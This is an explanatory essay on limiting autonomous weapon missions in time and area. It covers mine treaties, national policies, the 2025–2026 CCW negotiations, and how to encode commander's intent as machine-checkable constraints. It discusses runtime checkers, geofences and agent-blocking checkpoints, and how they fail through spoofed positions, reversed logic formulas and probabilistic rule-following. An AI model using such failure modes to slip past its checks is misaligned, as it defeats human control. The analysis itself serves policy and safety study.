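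A six-week mission in the desert would still be hard to defend, because the other assumptions can fail even in an empty area. The drone's navigation drifts there as it does anywhere else. If the commander expects a ceasefire after thirty days on average, with the same chance at every moment until it comes, the chance of one is 1.4% during a ten-hour mission and 75% during 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Article 36 also lists a change in the commander's own intent as a reason why control weakens with time. The main reasons to keep a mission in empty terrain short are therefore that the navigation drifts and that the purpose of the operation may no longer hold. A reliable radio link would weaken the second reason, since someone could then call the drone back.

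Some foreseeable changes call for a different timetable instead of a shorter mission. If farmers drive through the square to market from 05:00 every day, the commander knows this at 20:00. The commander could avoid this traffic by having the drone's authority to strike expire at 04:30. A mission of only two hours would still coincide with the traffic if it started at 05:00.

The Protocol therefore gives good reason to make the commander justify all ten hours with evidence about the traffic, the sensor and the enemy's radars. If the commander cannot say what might set off a strike between 04:00 and 06:00, those two hours should be cut from the mission. But the four articles do not set a limit that makes ten hours lawful and eleven unlawful in every case. An earlier ICRC position (2022) tied limits on duration and area to human judgement and control "in relation to a specific attack", which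 leaves room for argument over the size of an attack. The 2025 paper acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing rules, which is one reason the ICRC wants a treaty to spell them out. A later SIPRI report, which drew on a November 2022 workshop of experts, also found that how the rules apply is unclear or disputed in some respects.

SIPRI's 2021 study lists the United States with Britain, Russia and Australia among the states that see limits on autonomy as depending on what the technology can do in a given setting. On this view, nobody has to supervise a weapon after activation if the user can predict that it will make the required distinctions accurately in the expected conditions. That allows longer missions than the ICRC's approach probably would, but it makes the legality of a mission depend heavily on the evidence behind the prediction. For the drone itself,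 the right kind of evidence would be 300 complete ten-hour flights without a failure, not 3,000 one-hour flights. The commander could not use either set of tests to predict who will be in the square at four in the morning.

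## Which limits of time and area already exist, and which are being negotiated?

Two older treaties set exact time limits for mines, a simple kind of autonomous weapon, but the general rules on attacks do not specify a number of hours.

### Mines at sea and on land

Under Hague Convention VIII of 1907, states may lay drifting contact mines only if the mines become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. This also limits the area, because a mine in a two-knot current drifts less than four kilometres in that time. The hour starts when the people who laid the mine lose control of it, which may be later than when they laid it. In the radar hunt, the commander has no reliable link to the drone and so loses control of it on activation at 20:00. A similar rule would end the mission by 21:00.

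The convention is less strict about moored mines. They must become harmless as soon as they break loose, but while they stay moored, states promise only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time". States whose mines could not meet these rules in 1907 only had to convert them as soon as possible. Loose mines are still dangerous. In September 2022, one damaged a Romanian navy minesweeper in the Black Sea.

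The other treaty is Amended Protocol II of 1996, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN framework treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. The Protocol's Technical Annex sets two deadlines for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

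If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, all of them may be live during the first month. Up to 1,000 may be left after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. If the first mechanism fails as often as the treaty permits, the back-up must disable 99% of the remaining mines, or 990 of them. Those 990 no longer work as mines, but they still contain explosive and look the same as the ten live ones, so a clearance team has to treat all 1,000 as live.

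The Protocol also accepts a limit of area in place of a limit of time. Soldiers may lay long-lived anti-personnel mines by hand if they mark the minefield, fence it to keep civilians out and keep watch over it. The Protocol sets no maximum size for the field. Scattered anti-vehicle mines must, as far as feasible, stop working once they no longer serve the military purpose for which the army placed them, rather than by a set date. A mine cannot detect when that happens, so in practice its designers have to guess how long the purpose will last and build in a timer.

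Field results were worse than tests had suggested. GAO reported in 2002 that American forces had scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War of 1991. At the Pentagon's stated failure rate of about one in 10,000, roughly 12 should have remained. A clearance company found almost 2,000 in one of the seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield, though some were probably inert because their batteries had died. On that count, less than 2% of the total had failed, so the mines would still have met the Protocol's 10% standard.

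In 1997 most states went further and banned all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves, in the Ottawa Convention. Better timers would not have removed the main objection, which is that a working mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. The Protocol had also allowed long-lived mines in fenced areas and let states postpone the technical standards for up to nine years. A complete ban is easier to check than a rule about what is inside each mine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the Ottawa Convention because of the threat from Russia, but about 160 states remain.

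### What national policies require

American policy on autonomous weapons limits both time and area but leaves the figures to the people who use the weapon. The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 requires testing to ensure that a system completes its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant constraints on the operation, consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If the system cannot stay within these limits, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 edition had a similar rule about time but did not mention area.

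The radar-hunting drone has no reliable link, so it could not count on asking an operator and would have to stop. But this rule guards only against a machine that exceeds its commander's intention. If the commander intends a month-long hunt, a drone that stops after a month complies. The rule's term "engagements" also raises the same difficulty as "attack" does in the law of war. If an engagement begins only when the drone detects a radar, the rule doesn't cover the hours of searching beforehand.

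Britain's policy is similar in effect. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but accepted that this involvement can mean either supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating parameters beforehand. Those parameters can include an expiry time and a boundary, so a British commander could satisfy the policy without watching the weapon. The policy sets no maximum duration or area.

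China has concentrated on whether anyone can stop the weapon. Its 2018 working paper for the UN talks listed five features of the weapons it had in mind, including that nobody can terminate them once they have started, that they are completely autonomous throughout the task, and that they can learn and expand their own capabilities. Hardly any real weapon has all five. A drone that shuts itself down after a month would arguably lack one of them, so a ban on weapons with all five features would do little to shorten missions.

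### What armies do now

Batteries and fuel limit most weapons now in use more tightly than any policy does. The most common form of autonomy in Ukraine lasts only seconds. A pilot flies a small attack drone towards a vehicle and marks the vehicle on the screen. Software then steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. At 100 km/h, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds. The drone is more like the HARM missile than the Harpy in this respect, because a person has chosen the vehicle and its status has little time to change.

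Reports rarely establish how much more autonomy than this is in use. A Reuters report from March 2026, carried by ThePrint, referred to AI-assisted "semi-autonomous" weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, cautioned that public information does not always show how involved people were in a particular attack. The Russian V2U would be an important exception to the short missions if Ukrainian intelligence is right that it finds its own targets. No government publishes the expiry times or boundaries that its forces set on such missions, so outsiders cannot tell whether missions are short because commanders limit them or because batteries run out.

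### The draft of December 2025

The best-known proposal for international limits came from the Red Cross. In May 2021 the ICRC called on states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For the rest it proposed a combination of limits:

- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
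- on the duration, area and scale of use
- on the situations of use, for example only where no civilians are present
- on how people and machines work together, so that someone can supervise the weapon, step in and switch it off in time.

The ICRC did not attach any figures to these limits.

Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons within the CCW since 2014. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. The group consists of government delegations and decides by consensus. Its 2023 report recommended that states limit the targets, duration, geographical scope and scale of these weapons' operations when necessary. From 2024 the group worked on a draft for a possible agreement, and its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft after each round of talks.

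The December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) contains the fullest set of limits. Under this draft, states should ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. They should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate it in a timely manner, or that it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself, or both. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention.

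The radar hunt would meet these terms fairly easily. It has an expiry time, a square to stay in, one type of target and at most four strikes. If the clock disables the drone's weapons at 06:00, the drone may not need a radio link, because the draft accepts a built-in mechanism in place of deactivation by a person. If the drone had found no radars by then, it could not extend its own mission to 08:00. But the draft sets no maximum number of hours, square kilometres or strikes, so a drone with an expiry time 30 days away, a square of 200 km by 200 km and forty missiles would also have every kind of limit in the draft.

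The draft could still rule out the month-long hunt through a separate prohibition on using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The ICRC derives the same duty to foresee a weapon's effects from existing law. A commander who cannot say what might trigger a strike in the third week would break the prohibition, whatever expiry time the drone had.

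The prohibition is also firmer than the limits. The limits appear in a non-exhaustive list of measures that states "should" take. Limiting duration is one suggested way to control the effects, so a state could argue that it had restricted the area and the targets instead. Under a later paragraph, states "must" take all the prohibitions, requirements and measures into account when they design, develop and use the weapons, but a state can take a time limit into account without setting one.

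### What changed by September 2026

The chair circulated a new draft in July 2026, and the group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Comments from the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, together with records of the meetings, make it possible to follow most of the clauses that affect long missions:

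| Clause | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | States "should" use them | Kept | Probably kept |
| Restriction to military objects | States "should" apply it | Removed | Apparently still absent |
| Deactivation or self-neutralisation | States "should" ensure it | Kept | Probably kept |
| Ban on use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Kept | Apparently kept |
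| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Required | Removed |
| Regard for ethical considerations | States "should" ensure it | Kept | Removed |

The July column draws on two documents that urged governments to preserve the draft. Human Rights Watch's statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), singled out paragraph 36, which restricted scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements, and included the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also asked governments to keep that paragraph in full, but objected that the draft no longer confined the weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and proposed restoring that limit.

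The example of the borrowed lorry showed why that restriction matters for duration. Without it, states could set the same ten-hour limit for a weapon that attacks radars and for one that attacks vehicles that are military targets only while soldiers are using them.

The final text probably keeps the limits on time and space. The strongest evidence is Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which lists what governments removed at the last session and blames Russia and the United States, among others. The list doesn't include those limits, and Human Rights Watch would probably have mentioned their loss, because it had asked governments to keep them a few days earlier. The chair also told a preparatory meeting later in September that the report specifies how states exercise human judgement and control, according to the United Nations'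 transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

None of these accounts mentions a maximum number of hours or square kilometres. The final report very probably has none, because a figure would have been the most concrete rule in the text and governments would have fought over it in public. Negotiators in the same convention did agree on numbers for mines, but mines were an easier case. A mine's timer works much the same anywhere, and a manufacturer can test thousands of identical copies. By the rule of three, testing about 3,000 mines and finding none still working after 120 days would support the standard of one in a thousand. The risk of the drone's radar hunt depends far more on who enters the search square, which tests of the drone cannot predict.

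For long missions, the most serious loss from the July draft is probably the requirement that the functions that identify, select and engage targets be predictable and reliable. A government that wanted to send out a drone for ten hours would have had to show that these functions still worked properly in the tenth. The ban on weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate partly overlaps with this requirement, and the chair said that the final text still requires people to be able to understand the weapons' anticipated effects in different circumstances. But a government can more easily claim to understand a weapon than demonstrate how reliable it is.

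The group also had to decide which weapons its text covers. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A system is covered if people name only a class of targets and the system picks targets within it, but not if it attacks a specific group that people have chosen, such as a particular formation. The radar drone is therefore covered. The swarm that Just Security described would start outside the definition but might come within it once the tanks scatter.

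### How much the word "must" adds

The difference between "should" and "must" matters less than it seems to, because the September text is not binding. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described it as a non-binding document that could open the way to treaty talks, and noted that Washington had wanted flexibility on the exercise of human judgement.

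Before the adoption, Türkiye listed several paragraphs that use "must", including the one on effects that users cannot anticipate, and stated for the record that they only reflect obligations each state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on its reading even a "must" that repeats the Protocol's rules adds nothing to its duties. Paragraph 36, which contains the limits on time and space, was not on the list. This suggests that those limits were still worded with "should" on the last evening, but does not prove it, because Türkiye said its list was incomplete. Türkiye also maintained that the text does not require constant direct human control in every phase, and that a system may act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand, a description that fits the ten-hour hunt.

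Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that the resulting report was well below its expectations. It still called the text a solid basis and wanted to turn it into a treaty. Russia also welcomed the report, but it saw the group as a forum for discussion and found no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. Both countries could support a text that names kinds of limit without setting their size.

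### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what to do with the text. These conferences take place only every five years. At the previous one, in 2021, 40 countries wanted new law, but the conference agreed only to ten days of further talks in 2022. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for this outcome.

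According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported moving to negotiations by September 2026, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and under the consensus rule one objection blocks a decision.

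The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that delegates spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words and that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had earlier forced the cancellation of some formal sessions. One disputed word was "negotiate". Some delegations refused to have it in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

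The compromise gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to advise on the instrument's legal status, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol to the CCW. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

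### The case for and against binding rules

Supporters of a treaty have other arguments besides the danger to civilians. At the March 2026 session, Belgium said that commanders need a clear framework because they will have to answer for what goes wrong, and that arms makers and software developers want guidance for the same reason (UN transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Austria warned that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. For example, without a common limit on duration, two allies could launch the same drone over the same square, one for two hours and the other for two days, and each could claim that it had followed IHL.

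Opponents reply that international humanitarian law already applies to these weapons in full. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. It also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. If so, unnecessary restrictions would harm civilians too.

The United States objected more specifically to the draft's central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, an account of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the United States said that the phrase is a new term and not a requirement of IHL. It argued that states understand such terms differently, and that combining them into one standard would leave even more room for interpretation. It wanted the negotiating group to spell out the existing rules in detail, with specific measures that help carry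 them out.

This criticism of the phrase is fair, because a government that sets a 30-day expiry time and one that requires a person to approve every strike can both claim to exercise context-appropriate control. But an objection to vagueness is also a reason to support limits on duration and area, which are among the most specific measures in the draft. The American directive already contains both, so the United States could accept the limits and still refuse a treaty that would let others judge how long its missions may last.

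Governments that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the CCW, which decides by consensus. States banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions through independent processes, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the UN General Assembly as another place to start. In October 2026, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution that calls for negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. That is more states than belong to the CCW, but voting for such a resolution commits a state to much less than joining a treaty would.

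The Ottawa Convention, negotiated outside the CCW, is far stricter than the Protocol's limits of 30 and 120 days, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way might set maximum times, because opponents would not be there to block them. Their absence also means the treaty would probably not bind several of the countries most likely to send autonomous weapons on long missions.

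## How can a commander's intent be written as constraints a machine can obey?

A limit on a mission may come from a treaty or from the commander's orders. Either way, an autonomous weapon can keep to it only if someone has turned it into an operational constraint that the weapon's software can check. This is easy for an area or an expiry time, but much harder for the mission's purpose.

### What a statement of intent contains

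NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) describes commander's intent as a clear, concise statement of what a force should do and the conditions it should meet to succeed. The statement has no fixed format, but it usually gives a purpose and one or more objectives. NATO also wants it to cover the protection of civilians. The U.S. Army's version consists of a purpose, key tasks and an end state. Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, such as keeping a road open, and they don't specify which unit will do it. The end state describes the desired condition of the friendly force, the enemy, the terrain and the civilians when the operation ends.

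Armies write such statements because plans break down. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge so that a supply column can cross the river, and a flood washes the bridge away. Knowing the purpose of the orders, the lieutenant can look for a ford instead. NATO expects a stated purpose to help a force carry on without further orders when a plan fails, and to exploit opportunities when it goes better than expected. This style of command, which NATO calls mission command, goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Superiors explain what they want to achieve and why, and leave much of the "how" to subordinates.

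A constraint can't adapt to events its writer didn't foresee. Someone who writes "hold the bridge" as a rule for a machine has to anticipate that a flood could wash the bridge away and that a nearby ford could then become the crossing to hold. Otherwise the machine will keep guarding the site after the bridge is gone.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an earlier assessment of which principles of mission command suit machines. Risk acceptance gets a "Yes", because a machine can put a number on a risk and act on it. Mutual trust gets a "No", and commander's intent gets "Yes and No". Intent can limit what a machine may do, but battlefield uncertainty makes it less clear what those limits mean in a particular situation.

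Hepworth and colleagues still want commanders to treat autonomous machines as subordinates that act within the commander's intent. That intent would have to be in a form a machine can process, and Hepworth and colleagues point to two early attempts to provide one. JSwarm is an artificial language for guiding swarms, modelled on Jingulu, an Aboriginal Australian language. Onto4MAT is a shared set of defined concepts that lets people and machines in a team exchange information. Both make it easier to tell a machine what to do, but that is only part of what the lieutenant at the bridge needed.

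### The radar hunt, line by line

The commander's intent for the ten-hour radar hunt was "Silence the radars in this square so that our aircraft can cross before dawn." The table adds a few sentences that orders normally contain and translates each into something the drone can check. The distances and times in the last column are invented.

| Part of the order | What the commander writes | What the drone checks before it fires |
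|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "So that our aircraft can cross before dawn" | Nothing |
| Permitted effect | "Silence the radars" | It has not yet fired at this radar, or the radar has transmitted again since |
| Targets | "Enemy air-defence radars of this type" | The signal and the truck's outline both match, and the signal is less than 30 seconds old |
| Exclusions | "Do not endanger civilians" | Its sensors show no people and no other vehicle within 150 metres of the target |
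| Area | "In this square" | The target is inside the square, even after allowing for the largest possible navigation error |
| Start | "From 20:00" | The clock has reached 20:00 and an operator has activated the drone |
| Expiry | "Until 06:00" | The missile would land before 06:00 |
| Number of strikes | "Four missiles at most" | It has launched fewer than four |
| When to stop or ask | "If in doubt, ask" | It has a reliable position fix and its sensors agree |

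Nearly every row required a decision that the commander's sentence left open. The area check uses the target's position because a missile can fly out of the square while the drone stays inside it. In the last row, "ask" became "hold fire" because the drone has no reliable link to ask over. Someone also had to choose the 150-metre distance, which depends on the size of the blast and how well the sensors can find people under trees or roofs.

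A well-chosen constraint can express part of the commander's purpose. If the enemy crews learn that a drone is overhead and switch off their radars until morning, the aircraft can cross safely and nobody needs to fire. Because the constraint requires a radar signal less than 30 seconds old, the drone leaves those radars alone. A drone that identified targets only by their outlines would keep targeting the silent radar trucks, even though they no longer threatened anyone.

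The first row stays empty because no sensor on the drone can detect whether the aircraft are still coming. The expiry time is a rough substitute, since it stays at 06:00 even if the aircraft cross early.

Political aims are even harder to write as constraints. Suppose the government adds "avoid provoking a wider war". An officer could forbid strikes within ten kilometres of a neighbouring country and on vehicles with foreign markings. The drone could obey both rules and still kill that country's military advisers in an unmarked radar van. The rules would also block some strikes that would provoke nobody. Whether a strike widens the war depends on how another government interprets it, and perhaps on any diplomatic talks under way at the time.

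A list of forbidden strikes also leaves out the harm of doing nothing. In the chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) imagines an uncrewed vessel that passes a stranded boat carrying citizens of its own country. Helping them may reveal the vessel's position. A human captain would have to weigh that risk against the harm of leaving them, but a vessel with only a list of prohibitions would sail on.

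### Two of the constraints in temporal logic

The phrases in the last column of the table still leave room for misunderstanding. Temporal logic removes some of it. It is a notation for statements about how events follow one another in time, and software can check a sequence of events against such a statement. In linear temporal logic, the most common kind, a mission is a series of moments, and simple statements such as "the drone fires" are true or false at each one. The checks on area, expiry and target combine into one formula:

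G(fire → (inside ∧ early ∧ match))

- *fire* is true at a moment when the drone launches a missile.
- *inside* is true if the target is in the square after allowing for navigation error.
- *early* is true if the missile would land before 06:00.
- *match* is true if the signal and outline fit the target profile and the signal is recent.
- G means "at every moment from now on", → means "if … then", and ∧ means "and".

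Throughout the mission, the drone may fire only if the target is inside the square, the missile will land before 06:00 and the target matches the profile.

The rule for a lost position fix needs a sense of order:

G(lost → (¬fire W fixed))

*Lost* is true when the drone loses its position fix, *fixed* is true when it has a reliable fix again, and ¬ means "not". W, or "weak until", means that the statement on its left must stay true until the one on its right becomes true, or for the rest of the mission if that never happens. So whenever the drone loses its fix, it must not fire until it has a new one. The ordinary "until", written U, would also require the fix to return, which nobody can guarantee under jamming.

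A drone that never fires satisfies both formulas, because they restrict what it may do but set no goal. Expressing a goal requires another operator, F, which means "now or at some later moment". F(silent) means that the radars are silent now or will be later. Software can never detect a violation of this formula, because the radars might still fall silent. If the goal had a deadline of dawn, software could detect a failure to meet it, but only at dawn, which is too late to prevent a bad strike at 03:00.

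For this reason, prohibitions suit automatic checking during a mission much better than purposes do. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) similarly recommends using formal methods for "envelope-level properties", the limits within which a system must stay, because a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than a property that engineers can prove.

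The formulas are also only as reliable as the measurements they use. *Match* comes from recognition software, and Devitt describes how a sensor could report an enemy truck with 95% confidence when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs that the enemy built to fool it. The formulas would then approve the strike even though their logic contained no error.

### Can a language model do the translation?

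Few officers can write temporal logic, and most write orders in a hurry. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined*, commanders who are short of time usually state only the end state. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the translation from plain language into logic. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) reports that language models are now the most common tool for this and do better than earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks. Some translators use models small enough to run on local computers, so an army could use them without sending its orders to an outside company.

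*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) used three translators, which got about 2%, 15% and 48% of their formulas wrong. These figures give an idea of how much error rates vary, but they don't rank the translators, which had different target languages and instructions. Eight rows of the radar hunt's table contain a check. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all eight right would be 85% at the lowest error rate, 27% at the middle one and 0.5% at the highest.

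*SCP-NL2TL* deals with this by accepting a translation only if its confidence score passes a threshold, set in advance to keep the risk of error below a chosen level, such as 10%. That would suit a military staff, because an officer could translate the rejected sentences by hand. But a 10% risk would be far too high for a weapon unless someone also checked the accepted translations.

The kinds of mistake matter as much as their number. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models often succeed within a few attempts when a sentence divides clearly into a trigger, a response and a time span. But for one requirement, several models often wrote the if-then the wrong way round, in formulas that looked right. Applied to the first formula above, that mistake would give:

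G((inside ∧ early ∧ match) → fire)

This wording requires the drone to fire at everything that matches inside the square, and no longer forbids it from firing outside. A tired officer comparing the two lines at 19:45 could easily miss the difference.

Language models can also mistranslate words such as "unless". *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one, about a pair of navigation units, GPT-4o treated "unless" as a simple "not" and left out the "until" operator, so the formula no longer stated how long the rule applied. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably make this mistake less often.

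Newer models still often mishandle ambiguous sentences. "The two drones may fire four missiles" could mean four each or four in total. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tested models on rules for groups of agents and found that they often merged two such readings into one formula or gave only one of them. On 31 ambiguous sentences, GPT-5.4 scored 0.68 and the best open model, which the researchers had trained for the task, scored 0.63. With so few sentences, each score is uncertain by about 0.17 either way, so neither model is clearly better.

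A second model could check the first one's work, but the same study found that the strongest commercial models were the worst judges because they rejected too many faithful paraphrases. For a weapon, rejecting a good formula is a much smaller mistake than accepting a bad one, though it uses time the staff may not have.

Showing the commander examples instead of formulas is a more promising check. Software can generate short missions that a formula allows. Given the reversed formula above, it would soon generate one in which the drone fires at a target outside the square, and an officer who can't read temporal logic would spot the mistake at once. The method still depends on someone looking at the right examples, and it cannot reveal a situation that the formula has no symbol for.

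None of these experiments tested orders to a weapon. Engineers write aerospace requirements for other engineers to check, so error rates on hurried military orders could well be higher.

### Making the machine keep to its limits

Even a perfect formula needs a mechanism to stop the drone from breaking it. The simplest is a geofence, a software boundary that a vehicle may not cross. Armies already draw comparable areas for human gunners and pilots. In a no-fire area, nobody may shoot without the permission of the headquarters that set it up. In a kill box, aircraft may attack ground targets without further coordination. Both are defined by coordinates and times, so software can use them almost unchanged.

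Geofences depend on knowing where the vehicle is. In the earlier example, the drone lost its satellite signal at 21:00 and then drifted off course by a kilometre an hour. A fence that allowed for this would keep strikes at least as far inside each edge as the drone might have drifted. By 01:00, the drone could strike in only 144 of the original 400 square kilometres, and by 06:00 in only 4. The shrinking fence would eventually end the mission by itself. But this works only if the drone detects that it has lost the signal. If the enemy feeds it a false position, the fence stays at full size but in the wrong place.

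Standard formats for orders address an earlier stage, when a person tells the machine its limits. Battle management languages break an order into fields such as who acts, what they do, where, when and why. C2SIM, an international standard published in 2020, uses the same idea to connect command systems with simulations and robots. NATO research groups have used it to link several countries' command systems to simulated forces. A field for the place can't be ambiguous in the way a sentence can. The field for the reason is less useful to a drone because it only stores a label such as "enables the air raid". If headquarters cancels the raid, software could find every task with that label and cancel it, but the cancellation would have to reach the drone by radio.

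*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes software that would read an order written in ordinary text and identify the tasks and the intent of commanders one and two levels up. The design is meant for planning, and its example of a "constraint" is a river in the way, so someone would still have to write the rules for the machine.

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a more ambitious mechanism called an ethical governor. It sits between the weapon and the software that proposes strikes. It permits a strike only if no encoded prohibition applies and at least one rule of engagement calls for the strike. It then looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least damage to anything nearby, and blocks the strike if the damage would still be too great for the value of the target.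 In a simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries were on its list of protected places.

The simulation supplied the hardest facts to establish, that these were fighters and that this was a cemetery. Someone also had to assign numbers to the target's value and to the damage. Governments dispute whether anyone can program the comparison between the two in advance, as the section on the law of war explained.

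Engineers now build similar checkpoints for AI agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes languages in which testers write exact rules, such as which kinds of action need prior authorisation. A separate program then blocks any forbidden action just before the agent carries it out. The paper also describes "behavioral contracts", under which an agent follows a rule with at least a stated probability. For long missions, this is a much weaker guarantee. If a drone had a 99.9% chance of following a rule each time it examined a vehicle, independently of the other times, it would have an 18% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 200 vehicles.

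*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) extends the checkpoint to legal authority. Its design attaches machine-readable legal documents to each AI system. In a fictional military exercise, these include an operation order. Software compares every act with the system's authority, and either refuses any act that exceeds it or refers the act to a person. On a physical machine such as a drone, hardware would enforce the clauses, and when the machine had no connection, its authority would lapse at preset limits. The design is still a proposal, and the paper lists drafting among its limitations and empirical validation among the open questions.

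Runtime assurance is the approach with the best record in real aircraft. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify flies the vehicle, and a simple, verified controller takes over if the complex one is about to break a limit. The difficult part is switching early enough. A drone that flies at 50 metres per second and can bank at 45 degrees needs about 255 metres to turn away from a boundary straight ahead. With a one-second delay, the simple controller must take over at least 305 metres from the boundary. American F-16 fighters have carried a system of this kind since 2014. If it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, and it has saved pilots who had passed out.

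The ground is an unusually easy limit to enforce, because the computer has a map of it and can calculate the danger exactly. The drone's time limit, missile count and, with good navigation, geofence are almost as easy, and a simple program can check all three without artificial intelligence. No equally simple program can tell an enemy radar truck from a friendly or civilian one. A checker for that would need its own recognition software, which might make the same mistakes as the software it was checking.

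### Signing the limits in advance

Devitt's chapter proposes that commanders, who approve the constraints, write an "advance control directive" before they send a system where nobody can reach it. Devitt took the idea from medicine, where patients record in advance which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. The military version would describe the machine, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what.

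Commanders would prepare the limits through long practice in simulation. The simulator would run slow missions faster than real time. At a hundred times normal speed, a ten-hour radar hunt would take six minutes, so a commander could watch dozens of simulated nights in a day and change the limits after each one that went badly. This practice would probably improve the table above more than any better notation could. But the commander would see only the surprises that the simulator's designers had thought to include.

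The chapter acknowledges considerable evidence that advance care directives in medicine often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition. Devitt replies that machines are easier to plan for than patients, since people can restrict what a machine does and it will not change its mind about the agreement. But medical directives also fail because circumstances change after they are written, and a machine's consistency does not solve that problem. The chapter proposes a method but sets no limits of its own, so a directive could include every heading Devitt suggests and still authorise a month-long hunt.

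### When the radars change hands

Suppose the commander has written every constraint in the table correctly. At 02:30, a friendly patrol that nobody expected in the square before morning captures a radar truck. The patrol's engineers leave the radar running to study its settings. At 03:10, the drone picks up the signal. The radar is the right type, the truck's outline fits, the truck is well inside the square and the expiry time is almost three hours away. The drone has used one missile. The engineers are inside the truck, where the drone's sensors cannot see them, and no other vehicle is within 150 metres. Every constraint is met, so the drone fires and kills the engineers.

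The machine has met every constraint and worked against the purpose of the mission. The strike killed the commander's own soldiers and gained nothing, because the captured radar could no longer threaten the aircraft. The error arose because the order in the table was to strike "enemy" radars of a certain type, but the check covered only the type. At 20:00 this made no difference, because only the enemy had such radars in the square.

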